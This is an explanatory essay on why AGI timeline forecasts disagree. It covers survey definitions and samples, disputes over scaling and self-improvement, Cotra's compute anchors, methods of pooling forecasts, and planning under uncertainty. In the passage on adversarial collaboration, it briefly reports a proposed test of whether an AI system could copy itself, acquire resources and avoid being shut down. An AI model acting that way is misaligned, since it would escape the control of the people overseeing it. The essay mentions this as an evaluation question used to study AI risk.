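Pooling the answers to the two questions is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which one people understood better. It is less helpful for forecasting AGI defined as the ability to do most cognitive work, since both questions ask about *all* work. Forecast dates can also differ for good reasons when some definitions demand more than others. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete responses. The median respondent gave even odds that AI systems would collectively be able to do 50% of paid human tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. For a single system able to do 90% of the tasks, the median forecast was 32.5 years, compared with 25 for a collection of narrower systems.

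Definitions explain a lot of the spread between surveys. Framing adds to it, and Sarma and colleagues put its effect at 10 to 15 years even with the definition held fixed. Neither can explain why people who answer the same question disagree, or why the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation both moved earlier in the last two rounds.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and people disagreed about whether it was AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Astra fits a definition based on "a wide range of tasks"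 much better than it fits the Forecasting Research Institute's target, which requires a 90th-percentile professional's performance in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Researchers also disagreed when they were given the same definition of AGI. In the first days of October, Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. With so few respondents, the first figure could be off by about eight points even if the sample was otherwise fair. Still, they disagreed about whether AGI already existed,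 despite having the same definition and the same public models to consider. More exact wording would help, because "wide range" and "well-trained" leave room for interpretation, but people would still have to judge how far success on tests carries over to ordinary work.

### Who gets asked, and what they have in common

Surveys of different groups have long given different dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of HLMI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their 170 responses, most from 2012, came from four groups, including highly cited AI researchers and people at conferences on AGI. The people at AGI conferences made up more than 40% of the sample and gave the earliest dates. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference on human-level AI expected every milestone sooner, and with less uncertainty, than people at two general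 AI conferences.

Such conferences probably attract enthusiasts, as work on AGI itself does. People who know less about AI also sometimes predict earlier dates. Toby Walsh surveyed two groups of AI and robotics experts and 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI. The experts' median dates for HLMI were 2065 and 2061, while the readers' median was 2039.

These differences show that how respondents are selected affects the result, but they don't show which group is right. Müller and Bostrom's early date looked like a product of their sample when a broader survey gave 2061 in 2016, but eight years later the broader survey gave 2042.

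Incentives are also hard to correct for. People at AI companies have seen the newest systems, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. A well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect, and an organisation that works on AI risk may find it easier to raise money when AGI seems close. These incentives don't show that a forecast is wrong, but they do mean that outsiders need to see the evidence, and often they can't. For METR's November 2026 study of the pace of progress at Anthropic, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

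Many forecasters rely on one another. Cotra, for example, now works at METR, whose time horizons are a main input to the AI Futures Project's model. That project's forecasts influence people who answer surveys and bet on forecasting platforms. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan for feedback. They regard surveys, markets and compute models as independent methods, so they consider the shift of all three towards earlier dates a stronger signal. But the people who use these methods read the same results and often the same essays. If all three methods respond to one METR chart, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached a date separately.

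### Disagreements that remain when the target is fixed

People who use the same definition and data still disagree about how AI works and how societies change. Sarma and colleagues sort these disputes into three questions: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast capabilities will grow once AI helps to develop itself, and how quickly the effects will spread. Forecasters also differ in how much weight they give a recent trend compared with a long record of slower change.

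One such dispute can lead two people to different forecasts. Suppose they agree that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if current methods are enough, and a 10% chance if they aren't. One is 80% sure that the methods are enough and so gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032. The other is only 20% sure and so gives it a 20% chance.

**Are current methods enough?** Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system needs to learn how the world works from something richer than text, such as video, and use what it learns to plan. A language model that quickly learned unfamiliar physical skills without a new kind of design would be strong evidence against his view.

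Marcus holds that neural networks fail too often on situations unlike their training data, and that they need to be combined with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. He has said what would count as losing the argument. In 2022 he offered a bet that by the end of 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five feats:

- follow a film well enough to explain what is going on
- do the same for a novel
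- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

He later agreed on a harder list of ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who expects AI to manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. AI has since improved fastest at coding and mathematics, so the first bet may not depend on the kitchen task.

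Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, see no fundamental obstacle to current methods. It would be evidence against their view if several years of much larger training runs brought little improvement outside tasks that a program can score.

The Cybernews poll suggests that this dispute affects forecast dates less than one might expect. Of the respondents, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. But 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. The two majorities must overlap, so at least 18% of respondents both expected AGI by 2031 and thought it needed a breakthrough, which they presumably expect soon. A forecaster who agrees with LeCun about language models still has to estimate how long it would take to find a replacement, and AI systems that help with research could shorten that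 time.

**Will AI research speed itself up?** Opinion on this has shifted a long way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey by Grace and colleagues, asked about the argument that AI capable of doing AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes extremely fast. Only 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely. In the 2026 poll, 26.2% said that AI could already improve itself with little human help, another 21.4% expected this within two years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. The questions differ, since AI could improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion, and the 2026 sample is small.

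Kokotajlo holds one of the most aggressive views. His group's *AI 2027* scenario placed the explosion in 2027. He then moved his dates later but had returned to 2027 by November 2026, Mother Jones reports. Cotra said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though she also called for far more and better evidence. Even most people who fear such an outcome expect the extreme risks a few years from now rather than within months.

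Kokotajlo's forecast is unusually easy to check, since it depends on whether an explosion happens in 2027. Evidence against it would come earlier if the pace of progress stayed flat while AI took over more and more of the research. The opposing view, that experiments or human judgement will hold research back, would be weakened if several companies published data showing that their pace had doubled again without a matching increase in staff or chips. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

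**How much do bottlenecks slow AI's effects?** In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because firms and institutions take a long time to learn how to use a new technology safely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, provides some support. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year.

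These results are evidence against the claim that AI is already transforming the economy. They are much weaker evidence about when AGI will exist, because deployment can lag years behind capability. Kokotajlo can accept every figure in the survey, since in his scenario the AI companies automate their own research first. If firms soon handed consequential decisions to AI and productivity growth jumped within a year or two, that would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Those who expect an explosion in growth would have evidence against them if growth stayed near 3% for a decade after AI surpassed people at most cognitive work.

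Some forecasters disagree because they give different weight to base rates and trends. Those who rely on base rates point out that no country at the technological frontier has ever sustained growth of 15% a year, and that people have often been wrong about AI. Those who trust trends point out that METR's time horizon has doubled repeatedly for seven years. Neither approach is unreasonable, and each group can explain the other's evidence. Sceptics can say that all exponentials end, and believers can say that AGI has no real precedent. The most useful evidence will come from questions on which the two groups' predictions differ within a few years, such as whether gains on METR's tasks carry over to the messier work inside companies.

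### What opponents achieved by arguing

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, discussion should bring them closer. The 2022 tournament tested this by having participants forecast alone and then in teams, with rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions. After four months, the experts' median forecast for explosive growth was still about seven times the superforecasters'. The two groups' estimates of the danger from AI had not converged much either.

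The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were chosen for their opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

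Neither group moved much towards the other. Their main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of twenty.

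That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the next few years of evidence will settle the matter. Still, both groups thought it likely that AI more capable than people would exist by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement about risk was therefore about how quickly the harm might come. The exercise had only 22 participants, chosen for their extreme views, and took place in 2023. People with more moderate views might learn more from each other, and AI systems have since advanced more than the sceptics expected.

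### How the forecasts that can be checked have turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Among the early questions the institute scored from its 2022 tournament, the clearest example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups had also underestimated spending on compute. Todd later compared short-range predictions and found that they erred in the same direction.

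The 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, may be another example. It reported at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model without help. Models that complete a working week's worth of software tasks can very probably do both, about two years before that date, although nobody has formally judged these questions.

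Forecasts about deployment have sometimes failed in the opposite direction, by expecting systems too early. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked whether cars would be able to drive themselves anywhere by the end of 2021. Several companies had said they would have such cars on the road by about then, but none was available. A self-driving car has to handle rare and dangerous situations, and its mistakes can kill people, whereas a model that fails at a mathematics problem can try again.

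The experts' better results on AI benchmarks are a reason to give their near-term forecasts more weight than those of superforecasters. The implications for 2040 are less clear, because the tournament's questions all covered one period of unusually fast progress. The errors are therefore not independent, and anyone who had simply been more optimistic would have scored well on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is still underestimating progress. Correcting for that should move the panel's date earlier, but the benchmarks don't show by how much, because the panel's definition of AGI also depends on price, reliability and performance in occupations that no benchmark covers.

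## How to weigh analogies and models that conflict

Cotra's 2020 model gives a median date in the early 2050s. Davidson's base rates give AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, while METR's trend, if extended, has AI completing tasks that take people a working year by early 2030 at the latest. These methods rest on different assumptions about what AGI requires, and those assumptions can't all be true, so it doesn't make sense to average the results as if they were noisy measurements of one quantity. A forecaster does better to treat each method as a hypothesis, ask what people should already have seen if it were right, and move probability away from hypotheses that fit the record badly.

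### Updating between the anchors

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of the observed outcome if the hypothesis is true.

In 2020, Cotra lowered the probability that transformative AI would need very little training compute. AlphaStar's training run had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. If a run of that size, or one a few hundred times larger, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have paid for it already, because the profits would be so large. She therefore removed all the probability below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, none above 10<sup>27</sup>, and a steadily shrinking share in between, halving the probability at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

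The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of every other anchor's. Cotra allowed for these losses when she chose the weights. She described the result as almost a twofold update against the lifetime anchor, although a 30% loss reduces a weight by a factor of only 1.4.

Larger training runs now allow a stronger test. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train its model Grok 4 in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year from 2020, it rose 243-fold in five years, and the run was equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, which was 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before the cut and about 10<sup>28</sup> after it, but well below the short-horizon median of 10<sup>31</sup>.

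The medians alone don't determine how far the weights should move, because each anchor covers many orders of magnitude. As a rough model, suppose each anchor was a bell curve over the exponents before the cut, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. This roughly reproduces the losses Cotra reported. After the cut, 45% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 75% of the short-horizon anchor's lie above 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. The mixture of all the anchors gave an 89% chance that 10<sup>29</sup> would not be enough. If nobody has trained a transformative model yet, the lifetime anchor's weight falls from 5% to 5% × 45% / 89%, or about 3%.

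| Anchor | Cotra's weight | No transformative AI yet, algorithms improve 3× a year | No transformative AI yet, 10× a year | Transformative AI already exists, 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3% | 1% | 24% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 17% | 13% | 45% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 31% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 13% | Under 1% |
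| None of these | 10% | 11% | 13% | 0% |

The absence of transformative AI so far hardly changes the anchors' weights, because Cotra's mixture had already made that absence likely. The medium-horizon anchor keeps a weight of about 31%, which fits Astral Codex Ten's remark that a forecaster could drop every other anchor and get nearly the same estimates.

The strength of the test depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. At 1.3-fold a year, roughly the rate Cotra expected, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to only 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is only slightly above the lifetime anchor's median before the cut, and the anchor keeps about 4%. At tenfold a year, the run was equivalent to 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, above the short-horizon median.

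Whether today's systems count as transformative matters far more. Under Cotra's definition they don't, since the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. But a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best current AI should count as AGI, as Toby Ord mentions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), though Ord would set the bar higher. Someone who accepted the article's claim, and took such AI to be what the anchors were meant to predict, would give the lifetime and short-horizon anchors a combined 69%. There are also positions in between. A system trained in 2025 might take years to affect growth, so a gradual cut like Cotra's would be more appropriate for requirements close to 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP than the sharp one in this calculation.

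### Averages and mixtures

After weighting the hypotheses, the forecaster has to combine them. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2022 might think two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, transformative AI needs about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and under the other, about 10<sup>41</sup>. Each figure is uncertain by about one order of magnitude. By the later estimate of growth, the largest training run at that time was equivalent to about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest run five years later would be equivalent to about 10<sup>31</sup>.

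Averaging the exponents gives 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, a figure that neither hypothesis supports. If the forecaster keeps the uncertainty at one order of magnitude, the chance that the compute is affordable within five years is about 3 in 100,000. A mixture of the two hypotheses gives a 49% chance, because the compute is almost certainly affordable in time if the requirement is 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP and almost certainly not if it is 10<sup>41</sup>.

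Putting a wider spread around the average doesn't fix the problem. A single bell curve centred on 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP and as wide as the whole mixture gives a 26% chance within five years. It also puts 38% of the probability between 10<sup>32</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, a range that both hypotheses almost rule out.

Averaging exponents is reasonable when the figures are measurements of the same thing. If two laboratories estimate the brain's FLOP/s by similar methods, each with some random error, averaging their estimates should bring them closer to the truth. But the two requirements above differ because they assume different things about how efficiently people can search for a working design.

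### Linear and geometric pooling

Statisticians call the weighted average of probabilities a linear pool, and a mixture is a linear pool of whole distributions. The main alternative is the logarithmic (or geometric) pool, which multiplies the probabilities, takes the appropriate root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

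*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, a 2021 paper on pooling, gives the example of a meteorologist whose three models put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool, which is the average of these probabilities, is 35%. Converting them to odds of 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 7 to 3 and taking the geometric mean gives a probability of 31%.

The gap widens when one forecast is very low. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the linear pool is 5.5% and the geometric pool is 3.2%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) favours geometric pooling here because it takes experts seriously when they consider something very unlikely, and reports that it typically does better than linear pooling on real data. But if any one hypothesis assigns zero probability to AGI within five years, the geometric pool is also zero, whatever the other hypotheses imply. Geometric pooling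 of the two compute requirements above produces the narrow bell curve around 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the ordinary rules of probability give 5.5%. Cotra's anchors are closer to this case, since she weighted each by the chance that it best describes the true requirement.

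*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each method also breaks a rule that seems reasonable. A linear pool gives different results depending on whether experts update on new evidence before or after pooling, while a geometric pool gives the same result either way. Suppose two people give a hypothesis 90% and 10%, and then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Pooling linearly first gives 50%, which the evidence raises to 90%. Updating first gives 99% and 50%, which average 74%. The difference disappears if the forecaster also gives more weight to the person who assigned the evidence a higher probability, as in the calculation with the anchors.

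Geometric pooling fails when an event has parts. In this invented example, two people agree that AGI has a 51% chance of arriving by 2045 but disagree about when:

| | By 2030 | 2031 to 2045 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Second person | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Linear pool | 25.5% | 25.5% | 49% |
| Geometric pool | 11% | 11% | 78% |

The geometric pool gives only a 22% chance by 2045, although both people say 51%. No formula can satisfy both rules. Some statisticians reply that a pool isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't behave like one. But anyone who plans to act on the pooled timeline has reason to care whether its parts add up sensibly.

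Forecasters can also average quantiles, for example by taking the mean of everyone's median dates and the mean of their 90th percentiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this gives the same mean as a linear pool but a narrower distribution, and argues that it can be a better forecast. Linear pools tend to spread out, which Taylor and Meng call a significant limitation.

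Cooke (2022) found in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that averaged quantiles were often far too narrow. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts had estimated quantities in their own fields whose true values the researchers knew. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 studies, compared with two for equally weighted mixtures. This is partly because the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are, so two people whose dates differ by 50 years produce as narrow a forecast as two who agree. This is a serious defect for AGI timelines, where much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between forecasters.

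In a review of AI timelines, Epoch AI pooled the models linearly, because their assumptions conflict, and got a median of 2089. It pooled the overall judgements of people and forecasting groups geometrically and got 2045. It warned that the result for the models depends on the weights and even more on the pooling method. One reason is that the models' pooled probability rises only from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100, or about half a percentage point a year, so a change of five points moves the median by about nine years.

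### How much weight an analogy deserves

Setting the starting weights requires judging each analogy. An analogy deserves weight if the two things share the feature that produces the result, even if they otherwise look different. By this test, the brain's computation is a better guide than its energy use, and the lifetime anchor deserves somewhat less weight because it leaves out what a child inherits.

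It also matters whether an analogy supplies an estimate or only a bound. Evidence that a method would work with a certain amount of compute is a reason to remove probability from higher requirements, but not to expect the true requirement to be close to that amount. Karnofsky uses the anchors only as bounds. Cotra's evolution anchor is partly an estimate, because its distribution centres on 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, with a tail of lower values, even though the argument for it supports only an upper bound. Someone who accepted only the bound would spread that anchor's 10% weight over all the smaller requirements and get a somewhat earlier date.

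A good analogy should have predicted something besides the date of AGI. Cotra pointed out that her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only a little more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with the facts. But there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee, so this prediction could hardly have failed and adds little support. The lifetime anchor gave a sharper prediction, that investors in 2020 were drastically undervaluing AI companies and the inputs to their research. Investors have since valued them much more highly, but that fits equally well with any hypothesis on which AI becomes very profitable long before it is transformative.

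The last test is whether the person using the analogy would have accepted the opposite result. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's median a thousandfold but left the evolution anchor's median unchanged, partly because lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor. That seemed strange for a hypothesis meant to represent inefficient search. This reason is partly conceptual, but it also means that she limited how low the result could be before calculating it. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the adjustments, and the result that would make them abandon the analogy, before calculating a date.

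### Agreement between models, and doubt about all of them

Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence when the forecasters relied on the same information. Suppose two forecasters each start with a 10% chance of AGI by some year, and each then finds evidence that raises it to 30%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who started at 10% and learned of both should move to 62%, because each piece multiplies the odds by almost four. If both forecasters read the same chart, the estimate should be 30%. Linear and geometric pools give 30% in both cases, so they don't account for whether the evidence is shared.

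Averaging the two groups of forecasts in Epoch AI's review, one based on models and the other on judgement, would count some of the evidence twice. The judgement-based group includes Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from her own model, and Karnofsky's, which draws on several of the models in the other group. Together, these two forecasts have 29% of the judgement-based group's weight. Epoch AI warns that such judgements may already incorporate the models.

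Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, historians of technology and other outsiders, and having independent teams challenge the influential models. An independent model that gave the same date as the existing ones would be more informative than another extension of METR's trend. A different date would at least show which assumption the existing models share.

A mixture of models also assumes that one of them is right. Forecasters need to reserve some probability for the case in which none is, and decide how to spread it across dates. Cotra assigned her whole 10% reserve to arrival after 2100 or never, so doubt about the model could only make her forecast later. But the model could also be wrong because someone finds a method that needs much less compute. If she had assigned half the reserve to such methods succeeding by 2036, her probability of arrival by that year would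 have risen from 18% to 23%.

Here is the effect on an invented forecast whose models give AGI a 5% chance within five years and a 90% chance within twenty. The forecaster puts 25% on none of them being right, and in that case would give 15% and 40%:

| | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| No model is right | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Combined, with weights of 75% and 25% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% |

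Both the early and the late probabilities rise. But doubt about the models doesn't always raise the chance of early arrival. If the models had given a 60% chance of arrival within five years, the same reserve would have lowered it to 49%. Doubt consistently pulls a confident forecast towards what the forecaster would believe without the models. Astral Codex Ten criticises people who go on expecting nothing unusual because a forecast might be wrong, on the grounds that it might also be wrong in the other direction.

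Ord reaches a similar position in Forethought's essay, arguing that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that their own group sees more clearly than the rest. Many forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 at the time, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away.

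His argument is strongest against narrow forecasts. It is less clear how wide a forecast should be, because disagreement doesn't directly measure how uncertain the evidence is when people misunderstand one another's definitions or repeat one another's arguments.

### One probability or a range

Some philosophers and statisticians think that forecasters facing deep uncertainty should give a range of probabilities, such as "between 20% and 70% by 2040", and that anyone who gives a single number is claiming knowledge nobody has. On this view, a person's belief consists of every probability distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out.

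A range of probabilities can be understood through the bets someone would accept. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at odds that imply a 1% chance, bet against it at odds that imply 10%, and take neither side in between. A range can also distinguish forecasts that have the same single probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, but he could sympathise with anything from 25 to 75% for the AI forecast. One more good argument might move that forecast by ten points, while only evidence of cheating should change the coin's probability.

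The case for using a single probability instead of a range starts from the need to make decisions. Suppose someone puts the probability of AGI by 2040 at 20 to 70% and is offered two bets. One pays $15 if AGI has not arrived by 2040 and costs $10 if it has, and the other reverses the payments. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the first bet loses money on average if the probability is above 60%, and the second does if it is below 40%. Someone who accepts a bet only when the whole range favours it will therefore refuse both and give up the certain $5.

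Defenders of ranges can answer that people should judge the two bets as a package, or use a less cautious rule. But a less cautious rule must specify how to choose when different probabilities in the range favor different choices, and picking a middle value brings back the single number. Ranges can also make it hard to learn from evidence. If someone starts by admitting every possible distribution, with probabilities from 0 to 100%, any finite amount of evidence may not narrow the range, because some starting distributions are extreme enough that the evidence barely changes them.

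Forecasters who give a single probability can show how uncertain it is by also stating how far they would expect it to move after another year of evidence, or after a persuasive critic examined the model. Most decisions depend on whether that range includes the probability at which the best action changes. For example, if a safeguard costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth buying if the probability of that harm is above 10%, so someone with a range of 20 to 70% can buy it without settling on a number.

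### Choosing without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to the contingencies in defence planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation, then work out responses to each. Planners could do the same with a few AGI dates, provided the scenarios differ in more than the date. Forethought's essay points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies and governments may be in charge, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept.

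A robust option does acceptably well in every such scenario, even if some other option would do better in each one. Suppose a government agency wants to be able to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. It could spend its whole budget on contractors now, spend it on a laboratory and a training programme that will take until 2032 to produce results, or divide the money. The scores below are invented and measure how useful each plan would be, out of 100:

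| Plan | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2036 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors now | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Laboratory and training | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Divided budget | 55 | 70 | 75 |

Dividing the budget is never the best plan in hindsight, but it is never more than 25 points worse than the best. Choosing the contractors could turn out 90 points worse than the best plan, and choosing the laboratory could turn out 80 points worse. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would therefore divide the budget, and can reach that decision without using any probabilities.

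A plan chosen without considering probabilities can score lower on average than another. If AGI in 2029 has only a 10% chance and the two later dates are equally likely, the laboratory scores 86 on average and the divided budget 71. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview published in 2026, lists as a mistake choosing the plan that minimises regret when another would achieve more. With these scores, the divided budget has the highest average whenever the chance of AGI in 2029 is between 29% and 68%. Officials who think the chance is 35% and officials who think it is 60% can therefore agree to divide the budget, but those who think it is 10% have reason to object.

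The same interview mentions people who treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments and academics give early arrival more weight in their plans than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be giving it too much weight. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would probably still be in time.

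The agency doesn't have to commit its whole budget at once, and it can decide in advance what evidence would change how it divides the money. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for abandoning plans that assume a late date: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The agency might commit to moving its training money to contractors within a month of either event. It could also set a trigger for the opposite move, such as two years in which much larger training runs bring little improvement on real work.

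Triggers need exact wording because the date AI reaches a given project length depends on which tasks are measured. On METR's newest software tasks, models can already complete work that takes a person about a working week, and at a doubling every 3.6 months they would reach three weeks in about six months. On research tasks, however, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time only at lengths of a little over two hours. If that figure keeps doubling every five or six months, it will take between two and three years to reach three working weeks. If an agency defined its trigger only as "projects of several weeks", its officials would argue about whether it had been met. The agency could instead require an independent evaluator to find that AI can complete half of a set of three-week projects from ordinary companies without human help.

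The trigger also has to come early enough to be useful. If new contractors need nine months to get security clearance and learn the work, a sign that appears six months before AGI is too late. In that case, the agency should choose a shorter task as its trigger or begin the clearances now.
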